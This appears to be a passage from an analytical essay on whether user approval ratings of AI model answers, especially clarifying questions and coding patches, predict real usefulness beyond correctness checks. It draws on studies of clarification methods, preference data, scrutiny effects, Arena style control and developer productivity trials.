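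This is another reason to collect approval only for answers that have passed a check, provided the check includes cases where the user is wrong. This approach wouldn't work for the policy discussions in Naveed and Fain's study, where no check can decide which replies to keep. And a preference for the friendly correction wouldn't show that people were more likely to act on it. To learn that, the developer would have to see whether users changed the code.

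## Clarifying questions

One of the four replies in the date example asked whether the order file puts the day or the month first, instead of supplying code. It was the only reply that could have prevented the misread American dates. A user who just wanted a fix might have found the question annoying, and whether that annoyance would be justified depends on how much the user's answer could improve the code.

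### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the time and effort the user spends reading and answering it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the day comes before the month in the user's order dates. If it guesses wrong, the user will spend an hour finding and correcting misdated orders. The user therefore loses an average of 12 minutes if the assistant guesses, compared with two minutes if it asks.

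| What the assistant does | Day is first (80%) | Month is first (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the day is first | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Assumes the month is first | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Asks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The better guess costs 12 minutes on average, so asking saves 10. When the user's reply settles the matter, the rule is

ask if p × L > c

where p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of the question. With these costs, the assistant should ask whenever p is above 2/60, or about 3%.

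If the user would spot the wrong dates at once and could fix them in five minutes, the same ambiguity wouldn't justify a question. Guessing would lose the user one minute on average, so the assistant should just send the patch. A question also helps only if the user knows the answer. If one user in four doesn't know the supplier's convention, the average time lost by asking rises from 2 minutes to 5, which is still less than the 12 lost by guessing in the original example. Asking how many rows the file has would waste the user's time, because no reply would change the code.

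### Estimating the value of a question

Real requests don't come with probabilities attached. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that uses a language model to estimate them:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. A program turns the scores into probabilities.
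2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning. The average, weighted by probability, is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes several possible questions. For each one, it simulates the replies that users with different meanings would give, updates the probabilities, and drafts and scores a new answer.
4. The program subtracts the cost to the user from each question's average score. The assistant asks the best question only if it beats answering now.

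If users can correct a wrong answer, the method adds the value of those corrections to the value of answering now.

The paper includes a proof that free information can't make the expected result worse, as long as the assistant interprets it correctly and picks the best action. At worst, the assistant does what it would have done anyway. But the proof assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, so it leaves out any effect on how carefully the user reads the answer.

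Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, both played the user and judged the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the conversation ended with its answer:

| Method | Average number of questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until fairly certain what the user means | 3.86 | 0.522 |
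| Reason in words, then choose whether to ask | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Rephrase the known right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR did about as well as ordinary reasoning while asking half as many questions. The improvement over answering immediately was a modest 0.04 to 0.06, though even a model given the right answer scored only 0.619. The penalty for asking was also rather artificial. It applied only when a message went over a word limit, so the assistant could ask several short questions without being penalized, though real users would probably object to being asked five.

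When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its correctness was 0.56 to 0.57. It had learned that answering and waiting for a correction often took less effort than asking first. That is sensible if users notice mistakes, but the user in the date example would get no error message when the program read 4 March as 3 April.

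In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many as REVOIR did. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

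More reasoning didn't have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini used ordinary reasoning to decide whether to ask clarifying questions, it asked very few above the low effort setting, and its correctness improved little. The model seems to have used the extra effort to write a better answer to what it guessed the user meant.

All the users in these tests were simulated. People who checked a sample agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which reasonably supports the simulation. But a simulated user doesn't get impatient, and the developer still has to decide how much an interruption should count against the assistant. Approval ratings could help with that decision if developers collect them at the right time.

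### Why an immediate rating favours an answer

RLHF raters usually see the conversation so far and choose between two possible next replies. In the date example, the short patch looks finished and the question looks like a delay. A rater without the order file can't tell that the patch will misread it.

Language models tend to pick one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that this is because raters can't easily judge what a clarifying question will lead to, so they may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. They offer this as speculation and didn't test it on human raters.

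There is some evidence that the preference data developers train on favours answers without clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found questions in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. However, the preferences were synthetic, and the count included every kind of question, even a polite "Does that help?" Movva and colleagues found that the human choices in HH-RLHF also favoured advice over clarifying questions.

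Shaikh and Gligorić's team also counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see" in simulated emotional support conversations, using models before and after training on human preferences. After training, these were 7% or 12% less common on average, depending on the training algorithm, and the models were worse at using them where a human supporter had. Clarifying questions were rare to begin with, so this is better evidence about conversational habits in general than about clarifying questions.

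Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5 went from asking follow-up questions in 11% of its turns to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters, and it still often asked at different points from the humans. A developer therefore needs a signal that rewards useful questions and penalises needless ones.

Assistants seemed to ask too few clarifying questions in real use. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label conversations from two chat services. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. But people who played the assistant in a third dataset, mostly to help with simple tasks, also asked in only 2% of their turns, so the comparison with users overstates the problem. A clearer difference was that the AI assistants gave more than the user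 had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing the assistant. The AI assistants often supplied several answers instead of finding out which one the user needed.

The same logs suggest that early misunderstandings matter. In one service, users tried to correct or restate something in 12% of opening messages, often something from an earlier session. After one such message, the chance that the next message would also be a correction or restatement rose to 30%. Some of that increase must come from requests that are hard to satisfy however the assistant replies. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and assistants now ask clarifying questions more often.

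### Rating what the question leads to

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues judge a clarifying question only after the user has replied and the model has answered. They call the result a double-turn preference. A model drafts several questions and one direct answer to an ambiguous query. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to the questions, and the model then answers each user. Each draft's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

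The test used 1,960 factual questions and three small models, and measured success with an F1 score, which rewards a model for finding the answers users want and penalises wrong ones. Models trained on double-turn preferences scored 32.8 to 36.5, while models trained with an ordinary reward model, which judges one turn at a time, scored 28.3 to 30.9. All of these models asked a clarifying question every time, so the gain came from asking better questions.

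Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer chose to ask 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Asking equally often but at random scored 23.4.

This is a partial exception to the claim that correctness checks miss clarifying questions. The training signal was a correctness check, a match with a known answer, but the researchers applied it after the user had replied. A developer who knows what each user wants can therefore credit a question without asking anyone for approval. Such a check still doesn't show how much the user minded the interruption.

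Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations and include a rough measure of the user's experience. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user for the next few turns, and the reward is

reward = average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

Task success is measured by comparing the final work with a reference or by running its tests. A model judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the amount the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1.

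One example shows how the timing of a judgement can reverse it. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also lowercased the text and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked what the user needed. A model judge rating the helpfulness of the immediate reply scored the code higher. A correctness check on the immediate reply gave both zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The reward based on later turns was much higher for the question, and the code that eventually followed it passed all the tests.

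Wu and colleagues then ran a study with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an AI assistant. Some used the original Llama 3.1 8B, some used the same model instructed to ask questions, and the rest used CollabLLM. Everyone exchanged messages with the assistant at least eight times, rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole experience at the end.

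Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of people using CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39% of those using the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of both assistants that asked questions rose. A developer who collected only early ratings would have underestimated the benefit of asking questions.

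Instructing the model to ask questions was a poor substitute for training it. People took longer with the instructed model than with the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test of recognising ambiguity, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o.

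The study is good evidence that people can come to like an assistant that asks questions. It is weaker evidence that the questions improved their writing, because only the writers judged their documents. CollabLLM's training also rewarded engagement and brevity, so its questions may not explain the whole difference. People can also save time by checking less, so the time saved may be a less objective benefit than it looks.

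### Liking the assistant and checking it less

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether clarifying questions have that effect. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as finding a flat or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation immediately, and the other half answered two questions first.

Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For instance, a participant choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed the participant's choices. A program picked one of the two preferences at random for the third part, and for all three parts in the group that wasn't asked questions.

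Zheng and colleagues prepared all the recommendations in advance. Each participant saw one that met every requirement and two that broke one requirement each. For example, a faulty recommendation might be for a lock that people could install themselves, as required, but that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the recommendation against them. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

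| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt that it understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Usefulness of each response (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Time spent reviewing a response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
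| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |

Clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct responses by 15 points and of faulty ones by 13, so participants were hardly better at telling them apart. Explanations similarly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't change significantly with the questions.

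Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted the preferences of people who had answered questions. Requests for a change of preference fell from 19% of responses to 11%. The rise from 39% to 52% in faulty responses accepted unchanged therefore overstates how many more faults people missed, since someone in the group without questions who missed the fault but wanted a different option would not have accepted the response unchanged. The difference in how often people named the fault is a more direct measure, and it could be due to chance.

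The shorter review time is also ambiguous. It was shorter even for correct responses (53.3 seconds against 75.5), so less time spent on faults doesn't fully explain it. But people who answered questions had already thought about some of the options, which may have made the recommendation quicker to read. Zheng and colleagues didn't count the time spent answering the questions, so 25.7 seconds isn't the net saving.

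The best evidence that questions reduce scrutiny comes from comparing how participants who answered them handled different faults. When the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, they accepted the response unchanged 60% of the time and named the fault 23% of the time. When it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, the figures were 43% and 37%. People may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph that matched their choice. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations because participants who were asked questions also got a better-fitting answer, as they would from most real assistants.

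Participants' ratings did little to reveal these faults. On the seven-point scale, they rated faulty responses only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones. Participants who answered questions rated responses 0.28 points more useful when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, even though they were less likely to name the fault there.

The results are too close to show that an overall rating records the value of questions and a rating of each response doesn't. The two differences were 0.4 and 0.2 points, and participants were judging the assistant in one case and the information in a response in the other. The study does show that waiting until the end of the conversation isn't enough to make a rating reliable, because by then participants had seen the recommendations but hadn't bought the lock or moved into the flat.

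The study also doesn't show that questions do more harm than good. Every participant saw two faulty responses out of three, so the questions could not prevent faults, though they might in real use. If the acceptance rates in the table held elsewhere, questions would have to cut the number of faulty answers by at least a quarter to keep users from accepting more of them than they would without questions. That seems achievable where the main risk is misunderstanding the request, as in the date example, but less likely where the assistant's facts are wrong.

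### A better time and way to ask

Premise 3, that approval responds to what benefits users, needs more qualification for clarifying questions than for the other four qualities in the date example. Users will tend to undervalue a clarifying question if they rate it as soon as it is asked. If they wait until they have the answer, they may overvalue the question, because people who feel understood check answers less.

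Even if users rated the conversation after discovering any mistakes, a simple vote could still give the wrong result. Suppose 100 users have the ambiguous order file, and 80 of them have suppliers that put the day first. Afterwards, each user says whether they would rather have had the immediate patch or the question. The 80 for whom the guess was right choose the patch, which saved them two minutes each. The other 20 choose the question, which would have saved them almost an hour each. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favor guessing, although the group lost 1,200 minutes to wrong guesses and would have spent only 200 minutes on the question.

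A developer could avoid these problems with the following procedure:

1. Randomly choose whether the assistant asks a question or answers at once, and include some clear requests so that needless questions count against it.
2. Let the user reply, receive the answer and use it.
3. Check the result against the user's requirements, and tell the user about any fault before asking for a rating.
4. Ask the user whether the question was worth the interruption. Separately record the time they spent, including time spent replying, and any work they had to redo.
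5. Compare the average gains and losses, instead of counting which option more people preferred.

In the date example, this would mean waiting until someone had compared the imported dates with the supplier's invoices. That is much slower than collecting a thumbs-up, and many users wouldn't come back to answer. A developer could run the procedure on a small sample and use the results to set the penalty for asking a question in a method like REVOIR. PARADISE used satisfaction ratings in a similar way, to weigh the length of a dialogue against its success.

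Most of the evidence would then come from the recorded time and the check on the result. The rating would show how much of a burden the questions were to the user, which can't be measured by time alone. Two minutes of questions may be welcome to someone planning a holiday but infuriating to someone whose order system has just crashed.

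## Does approval predict usefulness once correctness is known?

A developer can accept that users care about clarity, scope and tone and still doubt that their ratings are worth keeping. Discarding approval loses information about usefulness only if, among answers with the same correctness result, approval still predicts the usefulness outcome. For answers that pass the check, this means

P(useful | passed, approved) ≠ P(useful | passed, disapproved)

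where each side is the share of those answers that turn out to be useful. The same comparison applies to answers that fail.

In two invented trials, users receive 60 patches that passed their tests. They approve of 40 and use 38 without rework.

| Trial | Approved patches used | Disapproved patches used | All patches used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative ratings | 32 of 40 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 38 of 60 |
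| Uninformative ratings | 25 of 40 (63%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 38 of 60 |

A developer who knows only that the patches passed should predict that users will keep all of them, and will be wrong about 22. The informative ratings reduce the errors to 14, because the developer can predict that users will keep the approved patches and redo the rest. With the uninformative ratings, the best prediction is still that users will keep every patch, so the developer is still wrong about 22.

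People can use approved answers more often overall even when their ratings add nothing to the test results. Suppose the users who gave the uninformative ratings also receive 40 patches that failed the tests. They approve of 10 and use one of those, and they disapprove of 30 and use three. Over all 100 patches, they use 52% of the ones they approved and 32% of the ones they didn't. The ratings now look informative only because people tend to approve of patches that pass, and the developer already knew from the tests which ones passed.

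Sixty patches are also too few to show that ratings are useless. The 95% confidence interval for the uninformative trial runs from a 28-point advantage for disapproved patches to a 23-point advantage for approved ones.

Studies rarely include everything the test needs. The maintainers in METR's review judged passing patches that nobody merged, and the programmers in Dibia and colleagues' study rated suggestions without using them. Most of the other evidence lacks either outcomes or a rating of each answer.

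### Coding votes and instruction following

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ability to follow instructions helps explain how people vote on its code. They evaluated 31 models and compared the results with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which had collected over 800,000 votes on coding requests.

To measure instruction following, they started with more than 800 rules from a popular linter. They merged overlapping rules, added some instructions about documentation, and dropped those that a test model already followed over 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. That left 30 instructions, such as keeping lines under a certain length, limiting the number of branches in a function, or documenting the code in a particular format. Each instruction has a verifier, a program that inspects the answer and returns pass or fail.

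Zhong and colleagues added these instructions to 1,140 real-world programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems. They then gave each model a composite score:

composite = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × pass@1

Instruction following here is the percentage of answers that obeyed one added instruction, and pass@1 is measured on the original problems, without that instruction. The weight α ranges from 0 (only correctness counts) to 1 (only instruction following counts).

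On the real-world tasks, the composite matched LMArena's ratings best when instruction following had 40% of the weight, as measured by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. By Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, the best weight was 70%. The best weights for contest problems were similar. When Zhong and colleagues tested each measure alone, instruction following predicted the ratings better on real-world tasks, while correctness did so on contest problems.

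For example, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same pass@1 on the real-world tasks (46.5% and 46.6%), but GPT-5 followed 82.9% of the instructions and Haiku 64.6%. GPT-5's rating was 97 points higher, so it should win about 64% of votes between them. However, o4-mini's rating was 42 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though o4-mini did better on both pass@1 and instruction following. Votes must also depend on something that neither measure records.

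The 40% and 70% weights don't measure how much voters care about instructions. Instruction following varied more between models than pass@1 did (65% to 89%, compared with 38% to 53%), so a weight of 40% gives it about as much influence as correctness. The best composite can't fit worse than either measure alone, because the weight α can be 0 or 1. Zhong and colleagues report that it fitted better by a clear margin, but they chose the weight and measured the fit on the same 30 or so models.

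The study is reasonable evidence that votes on code depend on more than correctness. It doesn't show that the code people voted for was more useful to them. The correlations are between averages for whole models, so we can't tell whether people chose the better of two passing answers. And the voters hadn't asked for Zhong and colleagues' line lengths or documentation formats, so the instruction score is probably a proxy for a more general ability to do what people ask.

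Another reason the result gives only limited support to approval is that a program measured the extra quality. A developer who wants code that follows instructions could add the 30 verifiers to the unit tests without collecting any votes.

### Adjusting votes for style

The ratings in that comparison had already been through an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They add the difference in length between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

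P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × z)

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

As before, σ is the logistic function and s is each model's score. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. γ measures how strongly voters lean towards the longer answer, and the program estimates it and the scores together from the votes. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. A model's adjusted score estimates how the model would do against answers of the same length and format.

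Length had by far the largest effect of these features. When Li and colleagues applied style control in 2024, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Style control can still change the order of the top models. In the September 2025 coding ratings that Zhong and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 38 points ahead of Claude 4 Opus without style control and 11 points behind with it.

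The adjustment may remove the effect of real clarity along with bias. In the date example, 75% of voters preferred the short patch to the curt patch, a gap of 1.10 in Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose the short patch is 120 tokens long and the curt patch 40, so z is 0.5, and suppose γ is 1. Style control then subtracts 0.5 for length and leaves a gap of 0.6, which corresponds to 65% of the vote. That adjustment is correct if voters were only impressed by the longer reply, but too large if they valued the explanation.

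Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that their analysis is observational and that length may go together with quality, for instance when an answer includes its reasoning. Arena gives a similar warning about a later adjustment for positive sentiment. Randomly varying the length of answers would show how much length affects votes, but a developer would also need to know whether people who got the longer answer did better with it.

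### What programmers liked and what made them faster

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, recorded both what programmers seemed to like and how quickly they worked. They gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI. Each of the other participants used one of seven language models, either as autocomplete, which suggested code as they typed, or in a chat window, where they could ask questions.

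A task counted as complete only when the participant's program passed hidden tests. The time per task therefore measures how long participants took to reach a correct result, which is close to measuring usefulness.

Mozannar and colleagues had two behavioural measures of approval: how often people accepted an autocomplete suggestion and how often they copied code from a chat reply. They also asked participants to rate the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10. These are the results for the three types of model that they tested in both forms:

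| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 s longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 s shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 s shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People liked CodeLlama-34b least on all three measures, although they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Chat users were 22.8% faster (confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). A developer who chose between the two models by approval would have picked the less useful one.

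Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. Many said its autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about ten seconds to arrive, compared with five for the other models. Despite these problems, the model still saved participants time.

The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table, because the differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 came first of the three models on every measure of approval and also saved the most time. With so few models, the study can show that approval is sometimes misleading, but not how often.

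Benchmark scores predicted the order better, but not the size of the differences. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's on HumanEval, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, and even that difference could be due to chance. Benchmark correctness therefore leaves much of usefulness unexplained, and the approval measures in this study explained little of the rest.

Programmers' behavior after accepting a suggestion was more revealing. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the program, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean approving of it.

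This evidence does not directly test whether approval predicts usefulness once correctness is known, because Mozannar and colleagues compared averages for each model and did not check whether each suggestion was correct. The tasks were also short, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards, which is when a clear explanation or a small patch might have saved more time.

### Feeling faster and being faster

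Longer tasks in real projects give people more chance to notice whether an assistant is helping. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial, tested whether they notice. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The recorded time included any changes reviewers asked for, and the projects had strict standards, so the finished work was probably about equally correct with and without AI.

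The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers weren't rating individual answers, but people who believe a tool saved them a fifth of their time would presumably approve of it. The trial shows that experts can be wrong about whether an assistant helped them, even after weeks of using it on familiar code, so waiting until people finish the work doesn't by itself make their judgement accurate.

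The developers' judgement could still contain information even though they overestimated the time AI saved them. If the error was the same on every task, they would still be right about which tasks AI helped with most. A developer could then use the ratings to compare answers, but not to decide whether the assistant was worth having. Becker and colleagues asked for one overall estimate at the end, so we can't tell how well the developers judged particular tasks.

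Developers may be able to tell, to some extent, where AI saves them time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed data from a later METR experiment. AI cut the time by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% over all tasks. This is one person's analysis, and it concerns predictions made before the work, not ratings made after it.

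The later experiment also changes what we should conclude about speed. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The 19% slowdown therefore describes early-2025 tools and shouldn't be treated as the current effect, but it is still good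 evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Meanwhile, people's estimates of how much AI helps them have grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording.

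Measures of usefulness need to distinguish speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report a huge increase in speed, even though the dashboard adds little to the project. An approval rating could likewise reflect the user's pleasure at getting something quickly.

METR had no independent measure of what the respondents produced, and it warns that self-reported estimates like theirs may be too high. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

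### When experts disagree

Approval can also look uninformative because people want different things. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences from 73 programming experts on 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one quality: the number of comments, how much they split the work into functions, readability, or how quickly running time and memory use grow with input size. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer one snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the other), with no neutral option.

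In one pair, both snippets generate Fibonacci numbers, but one has few comments and the other has many. Two experts rated the pair 1, favouring fewer comments, and the third rated it 5. The average is 2.33, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A developer who saw only the average would think the experts hardly cared, although all three had a clear preference.

Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average difference between any two experts' ratings of the same pair. For the Fibonacci snippets, the three differences are 0, 4 and 4, which average 2.67. Over the whole dataset, disagreement averaged 1.74 points, ranging from 1.49 for readability to 1.93 for comments. People who chose points on the scale at random would differ by 1.94 on average, about as much as the experts did over comments.

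A language model can match the overall distribution of people's ratings without predicting individual ratings well. GPT-5's ratings had a distribution close to the experts' for every quality except comments. But its ratings of individual pairs differed from the experts' mean by an average of 1.85 points, a larger error than three of the other four models made. A developer who checked only the distribution would have thought GPT-5 was a good substitute for asking people.

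This kind of disagreement could hide a real link between approval and usefulness. Suppose 40 users receive a patch with many comments and another 40 receive the same patch with few. In each group, 20 users approve, and 16 of them use the patch without rework. The other 20 disapprove, and 6 of them use it without rework.

Both versions have a 50% approval rate, and users keep each one 55% of the time, so a developer who compares only these averages will find no sign that approval matters. But if the developer matches each user's rating with what that user did, approval predicts use very well, since users keep the version 80% of the time when they approve of it and 30% when they don't. It would then make sense to let users choose how many comments they get, because no single setting would suit both groups.

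The experts in the study didn't use the code, so we don't know whether those who wanted more comments would have worked faster with them. But because the experts disagreed, averages for each answer are a poor basis for deciding whether approval adds anything to correctness, and averages for each model are even worse.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies matched a person's rating of a passing answer with what that person later gained from it. An experiment on coding assistants could do so as follows:

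1. Recruit people working on their own projects. Before they see any answers, write tests for each request and have another engineer check them. If the tests miss bugs, approval might appear to add something only because users noticed the bugs.
2. Ask each user how long the task would take without help, as Becker and colleagues did. Easy tasks may lead to both high approval and successful use, so the analysis has to allow for difficulty.
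3. Generate several answers to each request, pick one at random from those that pass, and give it to the user. Give some other users failing answers and analyse those separately.
4. Record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down once the user has read the answer. Score its clarity, scope and tone separately with a rubric, and run automatic measures such as instruction verifiers and the share of changed code that the fix needed.
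5. A month later, record whether the code is still in use, how much time the user spent reviewing and reworking it, and what faults have appeared. The people who collect these results shouldn't see the ratings.
6. Use part of the data to build three ways of predicting the outcome: from correctness and difficulty alone, from those plus the separate scores, and from all of these plus approval. Compare their accuracy on users whose data played no part in building them.

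If adding approval to correctness doesn't improve predictions of usefulness, a developer can ignore approval for tasks like these. If it improves them only when the separate scores are left out, approval carries information about usefulness, but the developer can get that information from the scores. If it improves them even when the scores are included, users are responding to something useful that the scores don't measure.

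The measure of usefulness has to include faults that appear later because, judging by the SWE-chat logs, users may keep code they haven't checked carefully. If users check a patch less carefully when they like it, approval could seem to predict usefulness when it predicts only whether they keep the patch.

The experiment would need many more than 60 answers. If users kept 75% of the patches they approved and 65% of those they disapproved, researchers would need about 650 rated patches, half approved and half disapproved, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the split were uneven or if the same people rated several patches.

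A company that runs a coding assistant may already have the test results and the committed code, but ratings are scarce. In the logs from Google's assistant, users rated 0.6% of turns. At that rate, collecting 650 ratings would take about 108,000 turns. Asking a random sample of users would be quicker and would produce more representative ratings.
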